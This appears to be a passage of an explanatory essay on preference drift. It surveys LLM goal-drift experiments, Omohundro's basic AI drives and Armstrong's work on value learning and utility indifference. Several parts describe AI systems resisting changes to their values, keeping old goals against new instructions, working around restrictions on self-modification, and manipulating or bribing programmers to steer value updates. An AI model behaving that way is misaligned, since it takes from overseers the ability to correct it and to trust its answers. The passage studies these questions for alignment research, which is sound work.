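In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same task. They measured drift by what the fund held at each step. When the fund was fully invested, the score was the share in the wrong stocks. In some runs, a newer model took over after GPT-4o mini had drifted. "Thinking" versions of models write out their reasoning before they act.

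| Test | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to abandon profits | 30 steps | Almost no drift, except in GPT-4o mini |
| Taking over a drifted fund under pressure | 10 steps, after GPT-4o mini's 30 | Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal; Qwen3-235B and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift |
| Taking over after a failed switch between goals | 10 steps, after GPT-4o mini's 42 | Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal |
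| New instructions that reversed the model's own goal | 15 steps before the change, 10 after | Standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept the old goal; the thinking version of Claude usually switched |

The takeovers show path dependence, meaning that a model with the same instructions can behave differently because of choices another model made earlier. But some of the drift may have come from confusion about the task. GPT-5 mini drifted less when the instructions explicitly told it to use the whole budget, including money the fund had already invested in stocks.

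The last row also shows that what counts as drift depends on what is being tested. Claude and Qwen3-235B failed to follow their current instructions, but an observer interested in whether agents preserve their goals might call them stable. The models may only have been continuing an established pattern, which would look the same as protecting a goal.

In a second task, models had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency room queue, while critically ill patients died and administrators objected. Most models recovered better after a takeover than they had in the investment task, but Qwen3-235B still drifted. A model that moves the sickest patients forward disobeys its instructions, but it may be acting on values it learned in training.

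*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) supports this interpretation. The three models tested readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to compromise on either. Violations tended to increase over time. A model that returns to values it already had has become less obedient, but its preferences may not have changed.

None of these runs establishes preference drift, meaning a lasting change in preferences without new information. The pressure often included arguments and news, and the researchers didn't remove the earlier messages to see whether a model that had drifted would return to its goal. If the model did return, the drift would be more like an order effect. Menon and colleagues' results also don't cover newer models such as GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.6.

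### Whether the models made themselves consistent

*Utility Engineering* found that larger models gave more consistent answers. This doesn't test Armstrong's prediction that inconsistent agents will turn themselves into expected utility maximisers, because developers built and trained the larger models, and the models didn't choose to become more consistent. Better understanding of the questions could explain much of the trend, since a model that misreads fewer descriptions will contradict itself less often. Mazeika and colleagues also made a change of their own choosing to the preferences of Llama 3.1 8B, to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

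Their closest test of how a model evaluates changes to itself used descriptions of futures in which its preference between two outcomes had reversed. More capable models tended to give lower utilities to more drastic reversals. This fits the argument that agents protect their goals, but the models were only answering questions about hypothetical futures. Arike and colleagues cite stronger evidence from 2024, when Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found that models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to. Resisting changes imposed by someone else is still different from removing one's own inconsistencies.

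A direct test would start with a model that has measurable cycles in its preferences and let it edit something that affects its later choices, such as its training data or a permanent set of notes. Some copies would face trades that exploited the cycles, and others would not. A third group would receive edits of the same size that the model hadn't chosen. If Armstrong is right, the cycles should disappear fastest in the copies that could edit themselves and kept losing money. Researchers could also give identical copies the same trades in different orders to see whether they all ended up with the same ranking.

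## Whether writing preferences down and fixing them prevents drift

An agent with permanent notes could use them to keep its preferences the same. Suppose the academic has heard from all three universities and ended up with the ranking A, B, C. She writes the ranking on a card and decides to keep to it.

She could be trying to fix the ranking itself, so that A stays above C whatever she feels later. Or she could fix the procedure for revising it, so that she can change her mind only in ways she has approved, such as by giving up the weaker of two conflicting preferences. She could also fix a particular choice by signing a ten-year contract for A today. This is precommitment, like Strotz's arrangement to spread his salary over the year. It holds her to A even if her tastes change completely, so she may spend ten years with A while wanting C.

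A ranking is harder to fix in place, because a card doesn't control what a person wants. If she later comes to prefer C, she can see from the card that her preferences have changed, but she still has to choose between the card and the new preference. By contrast, if a program looks up its ranking every time it acts and has no other source of preferences, its preferences will last as long as the stored ranking does. But having the goal in writing isn't enough by itself. The language models that managed a simulated investment fund had their instructions the whole time, and some still ended up investing for the opposite goal.

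### Why a program might store its goals separately

When engineers first build a system, its goals may be spread through its code. Omohundro argues that a system able to predict its own future would state those goals explicitly, because later versions will try to rewrite the code again and can serve its present goals only if it has made them clear.

Suppose a chess robot's code makes it move within three minutes. The programmer may have wanted short games, or may only have wanted to keep the processor free for other work. The code doesn't show which, so a later version that is about to install a slower but better search can't tell whether to keep the limit. If the robot has already written down that its only goal is to win as many games as possible, the later version can drop the limit.

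Writing goals down also forces the robot to decide how they compare. If it is supposed to play both checkers and chess, it needs a way to weigh them against each other, which a utility function provides.

Omohundro doesn't think engineers could get the same protection by forbidding the system from changing itself. If they blocked its access to its own machine code, or gave it a revulsion to self-modification, it would treat the restriction as another problem to solve. It might build a second program to do the forbidden computation, or add a new layer on top of its code and modify that. In his account, goals stay fixed because the system wants them to, and a restriction is much less useful if the system has a reason to get around it.

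The riskiest moment is when the system first writes down its goals. Suppose a robot's original code made it try to win but also go easy on beginners. If the robot records only the goal of winning, later versions will protect that incomplete goal as carefully as they would have protected the full one.

### Turning a person's preferences into a utility function

A person's goals are harder to write down than a chess robot's. Armstrong's messy synthesis is part of a research agenda he published in 2019, which aims to construct a utility function from one person's preferences for an AI to act on. He said on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that he favors utility functions because he wants something that won't drift further in a direction nobody controls, not because he admires them for their own sake. He also expects that as people get better at altering their own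 minds, the threat of pointless losses will push them towards utility functions, though they may have other ways to avoid such losses.

Observing the person's behaviour isn't enough to find the utility function. Armstrong had already co-written a paper proving that nobody can work out both an agent's preferences and how rational it is from its behaviour alone. If the academic takes contract C, she may prefer C and be good at getting what she wants, or prefer A and be bad at it. Armstrong therefore looks for preferences in the mental models people use when they imagine a situation and think of it as good or bad. His procedure has roughly five steps:

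1. Collect partial preferences, each of which compares situations that differ in one respect while everything else stays the same. For example, someone would rather not walk down an alley where she might get mugged. The questioner asks short hypothetical questions and records how strong each preference is.
2. Extend each preference to other situations. The fear of being mugged might become a general dislike of violence and theft.
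3. Separate preferences about the world from preferences about what kind of person to be, and both of these from meta-preferences.
4. Let the meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences they are about.
5. Combine everything into one utility function, using default rules wherever the person has no view about how to do it.

Suppose an academic's preference for a higher salary has a weight of 5, and her meta-preference for caring less about money has a weight of 2. The weight of the salary preference might then drop to 3. Armstrong doesn't want meta-preferences to win automatically, because a vague wish to live up to some standard shouldn't cancel a strong love for a particular person. To avoid loops, he puts preferences in a fixed order and lets each meta-preference affect only the preferences below it. He has no complete solution for preferences that refer to themselves,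 such as a wish to give less weight to all simple wishes, including this one.

For preferences about identity, the default rule ranks options by something close to their lowest score instead of the sum of their scores. Suppose the academic wants to be both honest and generous. One way of life scores 9 for honesty and 1 for generosity, and another scores 5 and 4. The second ranks higher by lowest score, 4 to 1, even though the first has the higher total, 10 to 9.

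*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot dislikes objects moving along the conveyor belt towards the exit, but has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg anywhere else. When no preference connects two groups of options, the default rule gives both groups the same average value. As a result, an egg at the start of the belt gets a higher value than an egg on the floor, although the robot never expressed this preference. The robot also has a meta-preference that only the bins should matter, which removes the mistake. Without it, the mistake would have become a permanent part of the utility function.

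The finished function describes the person at one time. Armstrong considers averaging the person's preferences over a period, but a short period gives too much weight to passing urges, and a long one allows more drift and manipulation.

He also expects people to object when an AI tells them what they really prefer, partly because people dislike having values imposed on them. He suggests involving the person in the construction. He has even said that if the function seemed safe enough, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person's preferences towards it. One reader replied that people who found out would trust the AI less and might rebel more, which seems right. Such manipulation would also defeat much of the purpose, because the AI would be changing her preferences to match a record meant to protect them from unwanted change.

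### Whether the first answers are reliable

The value of the academic's card depends on the answers she wrote on it. The order of questions can change people's judgements and even the principles they endorse, so two versions of the same person could write different cards and then follow them equally faithfully. Armstrong accepts that asking a question can create a new preference, so he limits the questioner to short hypotheticals, which shouldn't put the person in an unusual state of mind.

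Randomising the order of the questions works well for averages over many people, because the effects of different orders tend to cancel out, but it does less for one person whose preferences form a cycle. If the academic follows the rule of never completing a cycle, she has to reverse whichever preference comes up last. In a random order, each of the three preferences is equally likely to come last, so the procedure doesn't favour any of the three rankings in advance, but she still ends up with one of them by luck.

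A better method is to ask her several times, in different orders, and use the disagreement between her answers as evidence of how firm her preference is. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, the robot has a meta-preference for subtracting the standard deviation of each preference's strength from its average. If she rates the strength of one preference as 9 and then 1, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 4, so its weight is 1. If she rates another as 6 and then 4, the average is also 5, but the standard deviation is 1, so its weight is 4. This stops unstable answers from having much influence on the final ranking, though it doesn't find a true answer behind them. Repeated asking works best when she can't remember her earlier answers.

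Some differences between answers come from a change in the agent's situation rather than from noise. The toy model also includes two robots sorting objects in the same room. Before they start, one robot says it cares equally about both robots' success. Once they are working, it cares mainly about its own score until it has caught up with the other. Asking the question in a different order wouldn't help, because the robot's answer depends on whether it has started the job. If the robot has a meta-preference about which answer to trust, the designers could use that. Otherwise, they would need another default rule.

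### Cases the ranking doesn't cover

Armstrong describes human values as contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and thinks only the last is really hard to deal with. Values are underdefined when a person has no preference about a situation because she has never considered it. He gives the example of an elected leader who starts to behave in an authoritarian way. People may have firm views about resisting tyranny and about tolerating election results, but this case resembles both situations, so they can decide either way without contradicting their earlier preferences.

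The sorting robot has the same problem when purple cubes and purple eggs appear. It could ignore them, sort them by shape for a smaller reward, or put them in intermediate bins. All three policies agree with everything it has recorded about red cubes and blue eggs. A purple icosahedron is even harder to sort because it is roundish like an egg but has sharp edges like a cube. A robot with sensitive fingers might treat it as a cube, while another might treat it as an egg.

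The card therefore can't prevent every change in behaviour. Suppose a university offers the academic a contract D, with a lower salary but no teaching. The card ranks only A, B and C, so she has to use something else to place D. If that has drifted, her choice will reflect the drift even though the card hasn't changed. She could also fix the procedure for extending the ranking, for example by always choosing the contract most like A, but then someone has to decide what makes contracts alike.

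Armstrong's reply is to avoid going too far from familiar situations. He allows for a hugely transformed future but rules out one in which our moral categories start to break down, because he thinks a large loss is more likely there than a large gain. In the toy model, living, floating and glowing objects start to arrive on the belt, and the robot can press a button to stop them. A robot that cares only about filling its bins has no reason to press it, since it can ignore the strange objects. But suppose it also loses 1 point whenever a cube leaves the room on the belt. If it can't tell whether a glowing object counts as a cube, and gives more weight to possible losses than to possible gains, it might give up as much as 1 point to keep the object away.

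This caution is sensible when a button exists and mistakes are serious. It is less useful against changes that nobody chose, such as a new disease or a new kind of contract that every university adopts. It also means missing some unfamiliar things that are better than anything on the card.

### When the terms stop fitting

A ranking can also become unclear when the agent learns that the world doesn't work as it thought. The academic prefers A because a full professorship is prestigious. If her university starts calling every lecturer a full professor, she can keep preferring contracts with that title or contracts with prestige, but not both. She didn't have to choose between them in 1955, so it isn't obvious which choice preserves her original preference.

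Armstrong's solution is to record what else people associate with a term. Many people prefer "natural" products, for example, and usually think of them as healthy, traditional and non-polluting. If new technology makes it unclear what is natural, an AI can instead check whether a product is healthy, traditional or non-polluting. Similarly, the academic could write on her card that she wants the respect of other scholars, and use that to decide what to do about the new titles.

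But the associations may conflict. Lab-grown meat might be healthy and non-polluting without being traditional, and the person may never have decided which mattered most. The method is also hard to apply to concepts that are unclear from the start. One reader told Armstrong that he valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having any. He thought people extend such concepts by doing philosophy, and that standard machine learning couldn't do it for them. Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't do this yet, though he thought the problem belonged to the earlier task of working out what a person's concepts refer to. Either way, the AI would need a way to tell which systems have such experiences before it could apply the stored preference.

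### Errors in copying and use

An imperfect agent may damage its record or apply it badly. Damage to the record is the easier problem to solve. Suppose a program restates its goals in new words each time it rewrites itself, and each restatement preserves 99 per cent of the meaning of the one before. After 100 restatements, only about 37 per cent of the original meaning is left. If the program works from the original wording each time, it never loses more than 1 per cent.

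The program can also keep spare copies of its goals. If each of three copies independently has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted, the chance that at least two are corrupted is about 0.03 per cent, so the program can nearly always recover the original by majority vote. This protects only against accidents, because someone who wants to change the program's goals could alter all three copies.

Extra copies of its goals don't help a program that reads them correctly but misjudges how to achieve them. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, expects systems to protect both their utility functions and the means by which they measure utility. If the chess robot's win counter starts counting draws as wins, the robot will play for draws even though its stored goal is unchanged. Small errors in choosing actions can also build up, as they did in the model of imperfect agents.

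Armstrong's ideal utility function would draw on millions of preferences that the person would express if asked, so a real AI could only estimate it, and probably not very accurately. But he thinks even a poor estimate would rule out most disasters. For instance, an AI might consider ending all human contact because relationships can be painful. People can easily see that hardly anyone wants total loneliness, so a very intelligent AI should see it too.

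A reader pointed out that the AI's intelligence seemed irrelevant if a separate program first calculated the utility function and then gave it to the AI. Armstrong replied that the AI would instead have a definition of the ideal function and try to work out what it implied. This answers the objection, but the protection now depends on the AI understanding people well enough to interpret the definition correctly.

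### An agent that chooses whom to ask

These difficulties are reasons not to fix an agent's ranking too early. Its designers could instead let it keep learning its values from people. But while it is learning, it already has some values, and those give it preferences about what to learn.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives the example of an agent that doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or cause deaths, and considers each equally likely. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmers first, and it will believe whatever they tell it.

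Suppose the agent judges its later actions by its present, divided values. If it asks, it has an even chance of baking one cake or causing three deaths. It gives each half value, so it expects ½ × (½ × 1) + ½ × (½ × 3) = 1. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at ½ × 3 = 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

In principle, this mistake is easy to correct by having the agent judge each outcome by the values it would have good reason to hold in that outcome. Asking is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, which is better than 1.5, so it asks. But suppose it has worked out that the programmers will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't, it can remain unsure, cause three deaths and score 1.5, so it again prefers not to ask. If its options were instead to bake three cakes or cause one death, and it still expected to hear "cake", it would give up as much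 as 1.5 points to ask.

An agent that understood people well would have many ways to get the answers it wanted. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or use leading questions or ambiguous words. Armstrong adds that an agent meant to generalise from simple examples could present whichever version of the trolley problem supported the rule it preferred. In extreme cases, it could bribe people or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers. Randomising the order of questions doesn't protect against manipulation if the agent decides which questions to ask.

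### Keeping expected values constant

Armstrong's first remedy borrows a rule about beliefs. If someone knows that tomorrow she will have good evidence for rain, she should already expect rain today. More generally, her present estimate should equal the average of the estimates she might have after seeing the evidence. Armstrong applies this to values and calls it "conservation of expected ethics". Write C(u) for the claim that u is the correct utility function. For every u and every action a, the agent should satisfy

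E(P(C(u) | a)) = P(C(u)),

where E is the average over what it might learn. An agent that knew the programmers would say "cake" would then already value cakes, and would have no reason to avoid asking.

The rule isn't quite strong enough. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, where the things are cakes and deaths, and will learn which is easier to make only just before it acts. If it learns nothing about its values, it will make three of whichever is easier and score 1.5 on average. If it instead expects the programmers to say that the harder one is right, it will make one of those and score only 1, so it would rather not hear from them. Yet cakes and deaths are still equally likely to be right, on average, so the agent satisfies the rule.

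The solution is to require the same equality given any fact h, such as the fact that deaths are easier:

E(P(C(u) | h, a)) = P(C(u) | h).

If the agent knows that asking would rule out deaths whenever deaths are easier, it must already rule them out in that case, so it has nothing to gain by staying ignorant. Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that meets this requirement, which he suspects may be too strong to be useful.

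### An agent that doesn't mind changing

He therefore designed another agent that has one utility function at a time and is indifferent to replacing it. It starts by maximising u. When its programmers send a signal to adopt v, it calculates its utility from then on as

v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u) + C.

Here u→v means the change goes through, and u→u means something blocks it permanently. Armstrong gives the block a tiny but nonzero chance, so that the agent can sensibly estimate what it would have achieved without the change. C is a constant left over from earlier changes.

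Suppose an agent's utility function changes from u, which counts cakes, to v, which counts flowers. The agent expects to bake 10 cakes without the change, or plant 40 flowers after it. Its utility after the change is the number of flowers, minus 40, plus 10, so it expects 10 either way. If it expected to plant only 3 flowers, it would subtract 3 instead of 40 and again expect 10. It therefore gains nothing by blocking the signal, provoking it or steering the programmers towards an easier goal. Once the change has happened, the subtracted and added numbers are constants, so the agent plants as many flowers as it can. Armstrong proved that such an agent acts as a pure maximiser of u before the change and of v afterwards.

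This agent fixes the procedure for revising its preferences and leaves the ranking open. It accepts changes that arrive in the approved way and resists others. But because it is indifferent to approved changes, it would dig up a whole flowerbed to bake one extra cake the day before it starts to value flowers. It also has no reason to preserve the equipment that lets programmers update its values, and might build helpers that lack it. The designers could give it a positive desire to learn, but this would upset the balance that made it indifferent. Armstrong thinks they could at least calculate the size of the effect.

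The agent also relies on its programmers to choose good values. It won't manipulate the programmers, but it will adopt a mistaken utility function as readily as a correct one.

### Reasons to let values change

Some writers doubt that anyone should try to stop values from changing. The blogger nostalgebraist has asked why we should assume that advanced AIs will optimise for fixed goals. In his June 2019 essay *Let Values Drift*, Gordon Seidoh Worley finds the usual worry about drift odd. *Value drift*, a page on the forum LessWrong, defines the term as changes over time in the values of a person or an AI, often in ways nobody intended. This definition is broader than that of preference drift, which excludes changes that new information explains, and some of the disagreement comes from this difference.

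Worley argues that when we say someone values altruism, we are describing a habit of acting in certain ways and finding it good, not something the person owns. People's actions change with their circumstances, and he thinks the wish to prevent this looks more like attachment to the present than a principled view that their present values are best. His main example is effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Some members worry that they or others will lose their commitment, but Worley would let that happen. He points out that we would be troubled if racists arranged incentives to keep one another racist despite the evidence, and he thinks the same objection applies to people with better aims.

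His critics thought this argument was hasty. One replied that every value has some cause that could have turned out differently, so if this were a reason not to protect a value, no value would be worth protecting. Worley answered that he wasn't telling anyone what to do, but he also said he wouldn't consider any value worth preserving against drift. The critic seems right about values in general, but doesn't answer the comparison with racists, which shows that a method for fixing values in place works equally well for bad ones.

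Another critic distinguished a person's present opinions from what she would value after thinking things through. If a good moral argument changes her mind, it brings her opinions closer to her considered values, so nothing important has drifted. If a cosmic ray alters her brain, it probably moves her opinions further from those values. The distinction is useful, but people can't always tell which kind of change they are undergoing. One person living near San Francisco worried that they cared less about extreme inequality after seeing it so often. To them, the change felt like getting used to inequality rather than being persuaded, but someone else might have called the same experience becoming realistic.

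A fixed utility function still allows a good deal of learning, as in the fluoride toothpaste case. Armstrong adds that someone can want to be an anarchist if anarchism turns out to make people flourish, and that learning whether it does may look like a change of values. But he accepts that many people see moral growth as part of who they are. He considered building in a gradual move towards less selfish values, but felt this was a cheat, since the person would already know where she would end up. Real openness to change would make her less efficient at getting what she wants now, and he thinks some people would willingly accept that.

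Whether a fixed ranking ends up with fewer errors than one left open depends on how accurate it is at the start and how it would otherwise change. Suppose a fifth of the academic's preferences are mistakes. If she makes them all permanent, that share will stay the same. Suppose instead that she leaves them open, and each year has a 10 per cent chance of correcting any given mistake and a 2 per cent chance of spoiling any given sound preference. In the long run, 2/(10 + 2), or about 17 per cent, will be mistakes, which is slightly better. If the chance of spoiling a sound preference is 5 per cent, the share rises to 5/(10 + 5), or a third, and making them permanent would have been better. But she has to estimate these chances using the same judgement that may be drifting.

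One of Worley's readers noted that stability matters most for an agent that will have a large influence on the future, such as a powerful AI, and much less for an ordinary person with ordinary values. Another thought that an AI with fixed values would be easier to make safe, because its designers would have to get those values right only once, whereas if the values kept changing, every later version would have to be acceptable too. But getting them right once would be difficult if the designers could never correct a mistake afterwards.

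Along with her ranking, the academic could write down what would change her mind, such as discovering that full professors spend all their time on committees. If she later prefers B for a reason on the list, she can treat the change as learning and update the card. If she prefers B for no reason she can find, she can wait a few months and see whether the preference passes. But she can list only reasons she has already thought of. If a moral argument she had never heard changed her mind, she couldn't tell from the card whether she had learned something or drifted.
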